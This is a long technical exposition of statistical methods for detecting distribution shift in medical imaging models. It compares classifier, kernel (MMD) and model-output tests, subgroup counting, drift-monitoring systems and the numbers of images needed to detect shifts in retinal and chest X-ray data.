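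The binomial test needs more images than necessary when the growing subgroup is small. If a subgroup grows from 2% to 4% of the images, the best rule labels nearly every image "source". When the held-out set contains equal numbers of source and target images, such a rule is almost certain to be right about half the time, so its accuracy varies much less by chance than it would if each answer were a coin toss, as the binomial test assumes. A permutation test accounts for this smaller variation. By a similar power calculation, it would need roughly 1,800 images rather than 15,500 if the network could recognise the subgroup perfectly.

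Accuracy also throws away the network's confidence. An image with a 51% probability of being from the source and one with a 99% probability both count simply as "source". Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, use the logit instead, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The logit is 0.04 at 51% and 4.6 at 99%, so a confident answer counts for far more. Their statistic is the difference between the average logits of the two held-out samples:

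T = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ f(yᵢ),

where f is the logit, the xᵢ are m held-out source images and the yᵢ are m held-out target images. This statistic has no simple binomial distribution, so the p-value usually comes from a permutation test. The test is cheap, because the network processes each image once and the shuffles only reassign the resulting logits.

In Cheng and Cloninger's experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, the logit statistic did better than network tests based on accuracy. They also proved that a large enough network gives the test power to separate two different distributions, under some conditions on their shape. If the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, the network size needed depends on the surface's dimension, not the number of pixels. This offers some hope for medical images, which vary in far fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest, but the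 result doesn't establish how many training images are needed to detect a particular shift. Koch and colleagues used the logit version for their classifier tests.

### The kernel test

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become more different, at a rate set by the width σ. The kernel test relies on the fact that, if the two sets of images come from the same distribution, a source image should on average be as similar to a target image as images within each set are to one another.

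Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures the departure from this. Its square is

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where E means the average, X and X′ are independent images from P, and Y and Y′ are independent images from Q. An equivalent definition accounts for the name. MMD is the largest difference in average value, between P and Q, that any function in a certain class can show, and the kernel determines the class.

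With m source images and n target images, the usual unbiased estimate is

1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first sum gives the average similarity over all pairs of different source images, and the second does the same for the target images. Both leave out the similarity of an image to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel and would inflate the estimate. The last sum covers every pairing of a source image with a target image. For samples of equal size, Liu et al. and Koch et al. use a slightly different version that leaves out the pairs xᵢ and yᵢ with the same index.

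In the permutation example, the source blur scores were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the target scores were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With the kernel exp(−10(x − y)²), the average similarity is 0.66 within the source, 0.83 within the target and 0.094 between them. The estimate of MMD² is 0.66 + 0.83 − 2 × 0.094 = 1.30. Shuffling the tags so that the "source" scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 lowers the estimate to −0.41. The true MMD² can never be negative, but an unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero to average zero when P = Q. The permutation test compares the observed 1.30 with the values from such shuffles.

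A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the product kernel k(x, y) = xy is not, because its MMD depends only on the two averages. On blur scores, the product kernel would miss a change from photographs that are all moderately blurred to a mixture of very sharp and very blurred ones with the same average. With a characteristic kernel, a properly calibrated test will eventually detect any fixed difference if it gets enough images, but that may be far more than a clinic will ever collect. The guarantee also covers only the inputs that the kernel compares, so a test that compares only features from an encoder can't detect a difference that the encoder has discarded.

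Liu and colleagues dealt with both problems by training the kernel while keeping the raw image in it. Their deep kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original images, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 that training also adjusts. The kernel separates the samples mainly through the features. The term with ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly and φ discards something important.

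To train the kernel, Liu and colleagues maximise the ratio MMD²/σ₁, where σ₁ reflects how much the estimate of MMD² varies from sample to sample when the distributions differ. For large samples, this ratio largely determines the test's power. Maximising MMD² alone can be misleading, since multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies MMD² by ten without making the test better. When they compared 400 real handwritten digits with 400 generated ones, the test detected the difference 99.6% of the time with a deep kernel trained on the ratio and 76.0% of the time with one trained on MMD alone.

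Koch and colleagues nevertheless trained their kernel on MMD alone, because the variance term had not helped in their earlier work. They used the same form of kernel as Liu and colleagues, whose Gaussian parts cannot exceed 1, so training could not increase MMD simply by scaling the kernel up. For retinal images, they replaced the original four-layer feature network, which had done badly in preliminary trials, with ResNet-50, a much deeper standard network. Their results therefore apply to one variant of the deep kernel test, and training on the ratio might have worked better or worse on the same photographs.

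The classifier test is a special case of the kernel test. If f(x) is the classifier's logit, the kernel k(x, y) = f(x)f(y) gives an MMD equal to the difference in average logits. A similar kernel built from the sign of f gives how far the classifier's accuracy is from 50%. Liu and colleagues see the kernel test's greater generality as an advantage for deep kernels, because training a classifier fixes the single direction along which the test compares the images. With a deep kernel, training fixes only a set of features, and the held-out images can still determine which combination of them differs most. The advantage depends on learning good features, and training an ordinary classifier is a much more familiar task than maximising MMD.

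Kernel tests also need more computation and memory. A classifier turns each image into one logit, so the image can leave memory afterwards. A kernel test needs the similarity of every pair of images, which means about half a million pairs for 500 source and 500 target images, and about 200 million for 10,000 of each. Because q compares the original pixels, the images also have to stay available. At four bytes per number, 1,000 colour images take up about 3.1 gigabytes at 512 by 512 pixels and 0.11 gigabytes at 96 by 96, before counting the memory for the comparisons. Koch and colleagues found the full resolution prohibitive and shrank the retinal images to 96 by 96 for the kernel test, which may remove small lesions and other fine detail.

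This computation is less of an obstacle with small images. Liu and colleagues report that their test's total running time was nearly the same as that of classifier tests, because training the network took most of the time in both. A tester can also divide the images into blocks and compute similarities only within each block, but the test then loses some power.

### The output test

The output test uses the task model as its encoder. A five-grade retinopathy model produces five probabilities that add up to 1 for every image. For each grade separately, the test checks whether the grade's probability has the same distribution on the source images as on the target images.

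For grade c, let F_P,c(s) be the share of source images to which the model gives a probability of s or less for that grade, and let F_Q,c(s) be the same share for target images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any value of s:

D_c = max over s of |F_P,c(s) − F_Q,c(s)|.

Suppose that 70% of source images, but only 55% of target images, get a probability of 0.2 or less for the most severe grade. If the gap between the two percentages is no larger at any other probability, the distance is 0.15. There is one test for each of the five grades, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each p-value from 0.05 to 0.01. With 500 images in each sample, a distance above about 0.10 gives a p-value below 0.01, so a distance of 0.15 counts as a shift. With 100 images in each sample, the distance would have to exceed about 0.23.

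The correction keeps the overall false alarm rate below 5% however the five tests are related. It is often stricter than necessary, since a rise in one probability means a fall in others. With only two classes, one probability is 1 minus the other, so both tests always give the same distance and the true false alarm rate is about 2.5%. Koch and colleagues saw this in their experiments with handwritten digits, where the output test's false alarm rate was well below 5%.

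This test needs no training on deployment images because it uses the task model, which the manufacturer has already trained on source images with diagnoses. A clinic can therefore run the test on its first batch and use every image in it. The reference predictions must come from source images that the task model did not train on. Models are usually more confident on their own training images, and that difference alone could set off an alarm.

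The output test has its strongest justification for prevalence shift. Suppose a model catches 80% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. When 10% of patients have the disease, it flags 17% of them. When 20% do, it flags 24%. As long as the kinds of images within each diagnosis don't change, the share of flagged patients has to change with prevalence, unless the model flags diseased and healthy eyes equally often. Rabanser and colleagues cite the general version of this result, which holds when the model's confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each answer for each true label) is invertible. They found that the test also works on many other kinds of shift, for which there is no such guarantee.

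The output test misses shifts that leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. If a grader's outputs are much the same for women and men, a change in the proportion of women will hardly affect them, and Koch and colleagues found that the test missed such a shift. Faint noise is another example. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the test detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

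A shift that this test misses can still harm patients, because the task model's errors can cancel out. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, a model that catches 80 cases and wrongly flags 90 healthy patients flags 170 people. At a clinic with poorer cameras, it might catch only 60 cases and wrongly flag 110 healthy patients, which is again 170. If the model's probabilities also have the same distribution as before, the output test cannot detect the shift, although the number of missed cases has doubled from 20 to 40.

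A tester can also run a kernel test on features from inside the task model, as Badea and colleagues did with chest X-rays, or on features from a network trained for another purpose. Like the output test, this avoids training a new network on deployment images, but the features keep more information than the final probabilities. Liu and colleagues caution that the test's success depends entirely on whether features learned for one task happen to reveal the shift, which is hard to know beforehand.

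### The data each test needs

| Test | Data for training the features | Images for the test itself | What the test keeps from each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test | Source and target images, without diagnoses | Held-out source and target images | One logit (or a right or wrong answer) |
| Kernel test with a learned kernel | Source and target images, without diagnoses | Held-out source and target images | Its similarity to every other image |
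| Output test | Source images with diagnoses, already used to build the task model | Held-out source images and all target images | One probability per class |

Suppose a clinic sends 400 photographs. With an even split, the classifier and kernel tests would train on 200 and test on the other 200, whereas the output test could test on all 400. The classifier and kernel tests can make up for the smaller test set if training finds a feature that differs strongly between the samples. If 200 photographs are too few to learn such a feature, the split only leaves fewer photographs for testing.

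### New tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to make the tests more sensitive without using more images. So far, researchers have tried the new tests on standard collections of digits and everyday photographs, but not on medical images.

One approach learns several kernels together. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, noticed that kernels trained for high power tend to end up similar, so that combining them adds little. In one of their examples on synthetic data, pairing a kernel with a weaker but different one gave more power than pairing it with a stronger, similar one. Their method computes an estimate of MMD² for each kernel, puts the estimates in a vector U, and combines them as

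T = n² Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U,

where n is the sample size and Σ measures how much the estimates vary together when nothing has changed. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ stops two kernels that carry the same evidence from counting twice. Training then maximises T, which rewards kernels that are both powerful and different.

The method also drops components that look like noise. After removing the correlations between kernels, it keeps a component only if its sign on the held-out images matches its sign on the training images. This selection could easily raise the false alarm rate, so Zhou and colleagues repeat it in every random resampling used to set the threshold. They demonstrated the test on MNIST digits against digits from an image generator, and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, against ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect new test images in the same way. The test had higher power than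 the four earlier methods they compared it with, including the deep kernel of Liu and colleagues.

Unequal samples matter more directly for monitoring, because a manufacturer may have tens of thousands of reference images and only a few hundred from a new clinic. Earlier theory for choosing a kernel assumed equal samples, so testers often discarded most of the reference set. Wei and colleagues worked out how the estimate of MMD² varies when the sizes differ, which lets them train the kernel for the actual ratio. When nothing has changed, the estimate from samples of m and n images varies about as much as it would with two samples of 2/(1/m + 1/n) images each. With 500 images from the clinic, using 500 reference images is equivalent to two samples of 500, and using 4,000 is equivalent to two samples of about 890. Even an unlimited reference set can't raise this above 1,000, so extra reference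 images only partly make up for having few from the clinic.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of objects and animals, and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of about 2,000 photographs meant to match it. They trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.1 and between 1,000 and 8,000 from CIFAR-10. Power rose from 67% with equal samples to 99.9% with eight times as many CIFAR-10 images. A method that had the same training images but compared equal samples reached 82%.

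A third line of work borrows from image generators. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from flow matching, a technique that trains a network to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. Flow matching blends a random source image X with a random target image Y and trains the network to predict the difference Y − X from the blend. If the two distributions are the same (P = Q), an equal blend does not show which image came from the source, so the differences Y − X that lead to any given blend average zero. Wang and colleagues extend this condition to unequal blends and prove that the extended condition holds only when P = Q.

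Their test trains a network on one part of the data to predict these differences. On held-out pairs, the test measures how well the predicted difference aligns with the real one, then divides the average result by the standard error. If nothing has changed, swapping X and Y reverses the sign of each result, so the test computes the p-value by flipping signs at random. It doesn't need a table of similarities between all pairs of images, but it does have to split the data, which Wang and colleagues name as its main limitation.

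On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1, the two versions of this test had power of 99.5% and 99.8%. MMD-FUSE, which combines many kernels fixed in advance and so does not need to split the data, was next at 94.0%. The deep kernel test had 83.3%, the logit classifier test 43.3% and the accuracy classifier test 40.1%. Wang and colleagues also compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, and real CIFAR-10 images with the output of four modern generators. With 1,000 images from each side, the better version of their test detected three of the generators more often than any other test did, but only 32% to 40% of the time. MMD-FUSE detected the fourth 79% of the time, compared with 60% for their test.

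These rankings depend on the details of the experiment. When the deep kernel test compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, its power was 74% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, 61% in Wei and colleagues' equal-sample comparison, and 83% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used resized images. Classifier tests did poorly on this benchmark, but Koch and colleagues found them the most sensitive of the tests they tried on medical images.

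## The case for monitoring by subgroup

A test on images has to extract from pixels information that the clinic may already have recorded. If a manufacturer knows which attributes affect its model, such as the patient's sex or the type of camera, the clinic can record them and count how often each value occurs.

Koch and colleagues simulated a shift to women only from source data in which women supplied about 60% of the photographs. The image test needed tens of thousands of training images to detect this shift, but a test on patients' sex could detect it from seven patients. If women were also 60% of the source patients and that share had not changed, the probability that the first seven patients at a new clinic would all be women is 0.6⁷, or 0.028. A two-sided exact test adds the probabilities of the equally or less likely results in the other direction, which are no women (0.002) and one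 woman (0.017). The p-value is 0.047, so the test rejects an unchanged share at the 5% level.

The result is only narrowly significant. Some statisticians double the smaller tail instead, which gives a p-value of 0.056, so they would need an eighth woman. The clinic also has to fix the number of patients in advance, because a run of seven women occurs after about 87 patients on average even when the mix has not changed.

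The image test uses most of its images here to learn to recognise sex. The table compares the sample sizes that counting and a classifier test need for at least an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming the classifier's network already recognises the group perfectly. The image test also needs as many reference images as clinic images.

| Change in the group's share | Patients needed if the clinic records the group | Clinic images needed with perfect recognition |
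|---|---|---|
| 60% to 100% | 7 | about 18 |
| 60% to 70% | about 180 | about 310 |
| 2% to 4% | about 600 | about 900 |

If attributes could be recognised perfectly from images, the image test would need at most about two or three times as many cases as counting subgroup members. Recognition is far from perfect in practice, and for an attribute that is hard to see in the images, such as sex, the test needs vastly more cases than counting does.

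Watching many attributes at once multiplies a clinic's false alarms, which is the usual objection to counting. The Bonferroni correction for this requires few extra patients when the change is large. With 20 attributes, each test has a level of 0.25%, and the clinic needs 12 women in a row instead of seven. For the small group that grows from 2% to 4%, the number of patients needed rises from about 600 to about 1,100. The correction becomes a serious burden only when the clinic tests combinations of attributes, because each combination contains few patients. So counting is the better method if the attributes that matter are known, few and reliably recorded.

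### Tracking recorded attributes

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for chest X-rays that combines records from each image file's header with image features from an encoder and predicted probabilities from the task model. The header contains the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray, the machine's manufacturer and settings such as exposure.

Every day the monitor compares the last 30 days of exams with a reference set. For numerical attributes such as age it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For categories such as sex it computes a chi-square statistic, which grows as the observed counts depart from the expected ones. The monitor then merges all these statistics into one score:

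score = Σ αᵢ (mᵢ − ζᵢ) / ηᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the statistic for attribute i, with mean ζᵢ and standard deviation ηᵢ during the validation period, so each term measures how unusual the current value is. The weight αᵢ is the strength of the correlation between that statistic and the model's performance on validation data. Soin and colleagues added hard cases to this data so that performance would vary. They reverse the sign, so a falling score means growing drift.

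One experiment simulated the failure of a filter that should have kept side-view X-rays away from a model trained on frontal ones. The model's AUC (the probability that it scores a diseased image above a healthy one) fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 when the stream included side views, and to about 0.75 when it contained only side views. The drift score fell to about −4 in the first case and about −8 in the second.

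In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a successor on 90,581 chest X-ray exams from Massachusetts General Hospital, dated between July 2019 and June 2021. The new version measures distances between distributions that don't grow just because the sample is large, and it takes its image features from a ready-made medical encoder. Higher scores now mean more drift. The score rose steeply in mid-March 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, and never returned to its old level.

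The records helped to explain part of what followed. The share of images taken with the beam passing from front to back rose from under 20% at first to more than 40% by mid-2020. The heart looks larger in such images, and the model became markedly worse at detecting an enlarged heart over the same period. This plausible link between a routine field and a drop in performance is good evidence for keeping records. It doesn't prove that the change in beam direction caused the drop, since the pandemic changed much else at the hospital. For example, inpatients rose from 14% of the data in the reference period to 28% afterwards. The records also weren't needed to detect the shift, since the image features and the model's outputs changed in the same month.

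The weights are a weak point in this kind of monitor. An attribute gets a high weight only if it varied along with performance before deployment, so an attribute that happened to stay constant then won't get one, though it could still matter a great deal later. The correlations in Merkow and colleagues' study also rest on very little data, because the three-month reference period contains only three separate 30-day windows. However, the three main sources had equal weights, and the correlations only divided the metadata's share among the individual fields.

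### Gaps and errors in the records

Roschewitz and colleagues point out that metadata monitoring detects only shifts in the attributes that someone collects, and that it cannot detect prevalence shift. If retinopathy becomes twice as common among patients of the same ages and sexes, every demographic count stays the same. Some acquisition changes are not recorded in any metadata field. *CheXstray* was designed around records, but Soin and colleagues included image features because they accept that a stream of medical images can shift without any change in the metadata, for instance when the hardware or the appearance of a disease changes.

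In another test, without any metadata, the monitor received X-rays from a public collection of 5,856 images of children. The score fell sharply. But children's X-rays are very different from the reference set, so this shift was much easier to detect than a change in the mix of familiar patients.

Wrong records have a limited effect on monitoring if the errors are random and their rate is steady. If staff enter the wrong sex for 10% of patients in both source and target, a change from 60% women to 100% looks like a change from 58% to 90%, which is still easy to detect. A change in the errors is worse because it can cause a false alarm. Suppose the mix is still 60% women, but a new registration form leads half the men to leave the field for sex blank. Women then make up 60 of every 80 completed records, or 75%, and the monitor will eventually raise an alarm even though the patient mix has not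 changed. The form would not affect a test on the images.

### Discovering the subgroups that nobody recorded

If the important attribute isn't in the records, a developer can look for it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues tried three ways of doing so in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

One way to measure performance by subgroup is to have an expert list the relevant subgroups beforehand and label the test images accordingly. Tested this way, a model that detected hip fractures with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% had a sensitivity of only 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on a less common type of fracture. The method works only for subgroups that the expert thinks of, and labelling every conceivable subgroup is impossible.

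Another way is to look for a pattern in the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a chest X-ray model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, but 80% of the test cases had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 looked respectable. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

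The remaining way is slice discovery, in which an algorithm proposes the subgroups. The version in this study works as follows:

1. Take all test images with the same diagnosis, such as pneumothorax, and extract the task model's internal features for each one.
2. Group the images with k-means clustering, which places k centres among the feature vectors, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups settle. Do this for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
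3. For each k, consider only clusters of more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are farthest apart.
5. Have a clinician look at the images in both clusters and work out what distinguishes them.

Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a clinician would have had a good chance of spotting the pattern. The method mostly failed on X-rays of limbs and joints, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, even though the model performed clearly differently on images with and without hardware.

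The search needs diagnoses because it relies on error rates. Once it has found a useful cluster, monitoring can continue without diagnoses. The clinic can assign each new image to the cluster with the nearest centre and track the useful cluster's share of images as it would any recorded attribute. Koch and colleagues see subgroup discovery as a preliminary step that could make later monitoring possible.

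Slice discovery also has a multiple comparisons problem. With k from 2 to 5, there are up to 20 pairs of clusters to compare, and the algorithm picks large differences, some of which will be due to chance. A developer should confirm any discovered weakness on fresh images.

Changes in how images are made can be especially hard to detect because training tends to make a network's features insensitive to nuisances such as scanner settings. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes this as a paradox for methods that cluster a model's features, since those features may not separate the affected images from the rest. A scanner change that alters the model's outputs must alter some of its features, but it may make healthy images resemble diseased ones, so that no distinct cluster forms.

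### Training the model to cope with any mix

Another response is to make the mix matter less. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, Σ p(g) L(g), where L(g) is the model's average loss on subgroup g. A large subgroup therefore counts for more than a small one. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest L(g) instead. For any new mix of the same subgroups,

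Σ q(g) L(g) ≤ max L(g),

so the loss on the worst subgroup is a ceiling on the average loss, whatever the mix becomes.

In the earlier retinopathy example, overall accuracy fell from 93% to 79% when poor photographs became common. A robust model that was right on 85% of both good and poor photographs would keep that accuracy whatever the mix. The developer would lose eight percentage points on the original mix and gain six at the new clinic, which may or may not be worthwhile.

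The ceiling applies only to the subgroups the developer named, and only while the images and labels within each one stay the same, so it does not cover ink marks or a software upgrade. Koch and colleagues also object that such methods usually require someone to know and record the relevant attributes before training. Poor substitutes for those records can make the method ineffective. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran group DRO on a Brazilian retinal dataset with subgroups discovered by an algorithm. Accuracy on the worst subgroup was 51.5%, compared with 60.3% for a method that retrains with extra weight on images an early version of the model got wrong. Li, Li and colleagues caution that group DRO is not well suited to missing metadata, so this result does not show how it performs with good records.

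### Allowing for expected changes

Some changes in the mix of subgroups are routine. If an eye clinic sees mostly elderly patients in the mornings, its staff don't need an alarm every morning. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) introduces a two-sample test that permits such changes. The user chooses a context c, such as the time of day, the camera or the probability that an image belongs to a known subgroup. The null hypothesis is that p(x | c) = q(x | c) for every context that occurs in deployment, so the distribution of c can change without violating it.

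The test sets aside the contexts of some target images, for example 25% of them. For each of these contexts, it computes a version of MMD² that gives much weight only to images with similar contexts, then averages the results to get the test statistic. This way, it compares photographs from cheap cameras with others from cheap cameras.

The test shuffles the tags "source" and "target" in a way that preserves their link to the context. Ordinary shuffling would break that link and give the wrong p-value. Suppose cheap cameras took 10% of the source photographs and 80% of an equally large target sample. A photograph from a cheap camera then has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89% chance of belonging to the target. The test estimates this probability for each context and uses it to reassign the tags at random, so cheap cameras remain more common in the target after each reshuffle. It then calculates the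 p-value as in any permutation test.

Cobb and Van Looveren tested this on artificial data with two subgroups whose proportions could change. The context-aware test's false alarm rate stayed near its intended level, even though an algorithm had to infer which subgroup each point belonged to. A simpler method, which resamples the reference set to match the new mix and then runs an ordinary kernel test, raised too many false alarms. The researchers also divided ImageNet into six broad classes, used the model's predictions as the context, and changed what some of the classes contained. The context-aware test detected the change more often than an ordinary kernel test when only one or two classes had changed, and the two tests did equally well when three or more had.

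A change that the test permits can still be harmful. The retinopathy clinic's loss of accuracy comes entirely from a change in the mix of cameras, and with the camera as the context, the test is designed not to raise an alarm for that change. The test suits a clinic that knows how well the model does on each subgroup and can work out the effect of a new mix, but it would be a poor choice as the only monitor. It also cannot assess a camera that is absent from the reference set, because it has no reference images from that camera for comparison.

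### Testing whether some subgroup has lost performance

A change in a subgroup's share matters mainly because of its effect on performance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a framework that tests for lost performance directly. The user sets a minimum subgroup size ε and a tolerance τ. For each of two possible reasons for a loss, the null hypothesis is that no subgroup larger than ε has lost more than τ in performance for that reason.

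Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected loss on a case x in the source setting, and Z₁(x) its expected loss on the same case in the target setting. If the relation between cases and labels changes, the test checks for a subgroup in which the average of Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) exceeds τ. If only the mix of cases changes, the test checks for a subgroup in which the average of Z₀(x) has risen by more than τ. The whole population counts as a subgroup, so the retinopathy clinic's rise in errors from 7% to 21% would qualify.

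There are too many possible subgroups to test one by one. SHIFT uses part of the data to learn where losses have probably grown too much, which yields one or a few candidate subgroups for each of the two reasons. It then tests the candidates on the rest of the data. Because the search and the test use separate data, as in the classifier test, the false alarm rate doesn't grow with the number of subgroups SHIFT could have chosen. If a test rejects the null hypothesis, a further stage checks whether changes in one or a few variables are enough to account for the loss.

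Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicts whether patients will need to return to hospital. When the model moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT highlighted the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant loss due to the changed mix of cases.

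SHIFT comes closest to what a safety monitor should measure, but it needs correct outcomes from both settings, which an imaging clinic usually lacks. Singh and colleagues also designed it mainly for tables of named variables. They suggest that it could work on images through extracted features or concepts, but they tried it on text rather than images. They also set the minimum subgroup size, ε, to 5% in their simulations. At that setting, the test would not examine Native American patients as a group in the EyePACS data, where they account for 1% of the test images.

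### Predicting the missing attributes

A clinic without records of patients' attributes could use a network to predict them from the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest this as a fallback, citing work by Gichoya and colleagues (2022) on recognising a patient's race from medical images. The approach could help most with attributes that are only faintly visible, such as sex. A manufacturer could train a sex predictor once, on tens of thousands of source images with recorded sex, then apply it to a small number of images from any clinic. A classifier test has to learn the distinction again for each clinic, using only that clinic's images.

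Li and colleagues built CAPRA, a system of this kind for photographs of the retina and skin and for chest X-rays. For each attribute, such as age group or image quality, one network predicts a probability for every category. The system then uses a small set of images with recorded attributes to correct probabilities that are too high or too low. On the retinal data, recording attributes for 2% to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit.

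CAPRA's subgroups matched the most important recorded attribute for 83.3% of the retinal images, 81.7% of the skin images and 70.5% of the chest X-rays. On the X-rays, a method that clusters heat maps of the model's explanations did better, at 84.2%. CAPRA's estimates of the performance gap between subgroups were also unreliable. It overstated the gap on the retinal images (19.0 points, compared with 4.9 using recorded attributes) and understated it on the skin images (10.8 points, compared with 33.4).

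Errors in predicted subgroup labels can hide a subgroup on which the task model performs poorly. Suppose a network correctly labels 83% of poor photographs and 83% of good ones, and 10% of all photographs are poor. Only 35% of the photographs it labels poor are then actually poor. If the task model is right on 75% of poor photographs and 95% of good ones, its accuracy on the group labelled poor is 88%, and the measured gap between the two groups is less than 7 points instead of 20. The network may also make different errors on images from a new camera, so an apparent change in the patients could be a change in equipment.

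Predicting a sensitive attribute also raises privacy concerns. A patient who declined to state their ethnicity could have a predicted one on file, possibly a wrong one. A clinic can reduce this risk by keeping only the totals and deleting the individual predictions, but then it cannot check which patients the network misclassified. Li and colleagues say such predictions are for auditing and should not directly guide clinical decisions. Even accurate predictions cover only the attributes someone thought to predict, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a monitor relying on them can miss the same shifts as one relying on records.

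## How many images it takes to detect a shift

A clinic that records patients' sex can tell after seven patients that it is now seeing only women. When Koch and colleagues looked for this change in retinal photographs, their classifier test needed 30,000 training images each from the source and new data, and still missed the change about one time in five. The same test needed only 150 images from each to detect a switch to photographs too poor to interpret. Most of the difference comes from how common the new kind of image already was in the source data and how clearly an image reveals the attribute that changed.

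### The best accuracy a network can reach

Suppose a subgroup makes up a share π of the source images and all of the target images. A network receives equal numbers of each and has to tell which set an image came from. An image from outside the subgroup must be a source image. An image from the subgroup is 1/π times as common in the target as in the source, so the best answer is "target". This rule is right on every target image and on a share 1 − π of the source images, which makes its accuracy

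½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − π) = 1 − π/2.

No network can beat this, and a network reaches it only if the images reveal the subgroup perfectly. Let s be the share of subgroup images that the network recognises as belonging to the subgroup (its sensitivity), and t the share of other images that it recognises as not belonging (its specificity). It is then right on a share s of the target images. Among source images it is right on a share t of those outside the subgroup, and also on the share 1 − s of subgroup images that it misreads, since these lucky mistakes produce the answer "source". The accuracy is

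½ s + ½ [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)t] = ½ + (1 − π)(s + t − 1)/2.

So the network's advantage over a coin toss is (1 − π)(s + t − 1)/2. The first factor measures how much the mix has changed. The second measures how recognisable the subgroup is, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect recognition. If the subgroup grows to a share ρ of the target instead of filling it, ρ − π replaces 1 − π.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a classifier's advantage, its accuracy minus one half, to measure how detectably two sets of driving scenarios differ. The number of held-out images that a classifier test needs grows with the inverse square of this advantage, so halving the advantage quadruples the number of images.

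### Which shifts the retinal study found hard

For each simulated shift, Koch and colleagues compared the full mix of EyePACS photographs with a target set drawn from one subgroup. They trained the classifier and kernel tests on a chosen number of images from each set, then measured detection rates on up to 500 held-out images from each.

The table gives the classifier test's results with 500 held-out images from each side. The best possible accuracy is 1 − π/2.

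| Target set contains only | Share of source images (π) | Best possible accuracy | Training images per side | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to interpret | 0% | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| Asian patients | 6% | 97% | 500 | 100% |
| Patients of African descent | 8% | 96% | 500 | 100% |
| Patients with a co-morbidity | 10% | 95% | 500 | 100% |
| White patients | 11% | 94% | 100 | 100% |
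| Images of adequate quality | 40% | 80% | 500 | 100% |
| Women | 60% | 70% | 30,000 | 79% |
| Latin American patients | 69% | 65% | 2,000 | close to 100% |

Women and Latin American patients were already the majority of the source data. Shifts towards these groups have the lowest ceilings in the table and needed the most training images. Koch and colleagues noticed the pattern for ethnicity and suggested that a shift towards a rare group resembles an out-of-distribution shift. The formula supports this, because the ceiling approaches 100% as π approaches zero.

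The ceiling alone would make the shift to Latin American patients harder to detect than the shift to women, but detecting it took far fewer training images, so ethnicity must be easier to recognise from a retinal photograph than sex. We can estimate how poorly the network recognised sex. With 500 held-out images from each side, a test based on accuracy has 80% power when the network is about 54% accurate. For women, that requires s + t − 1 to be about 0.2, for example 60% of women and 60% of men recognised correctly. This figure is rough because Koch and colleagues used logits instead of accuracy. If a network recognised Asian patients just as poorly, it would still be 59% accurate, and fewer than 100 held-out images from each side would give the same power.

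The study also varied the number of held-out images. With 1,000 training images from each side, the classifier test had these detection rates:

| Shift | 10 test images | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-morbidity | 36% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 63% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
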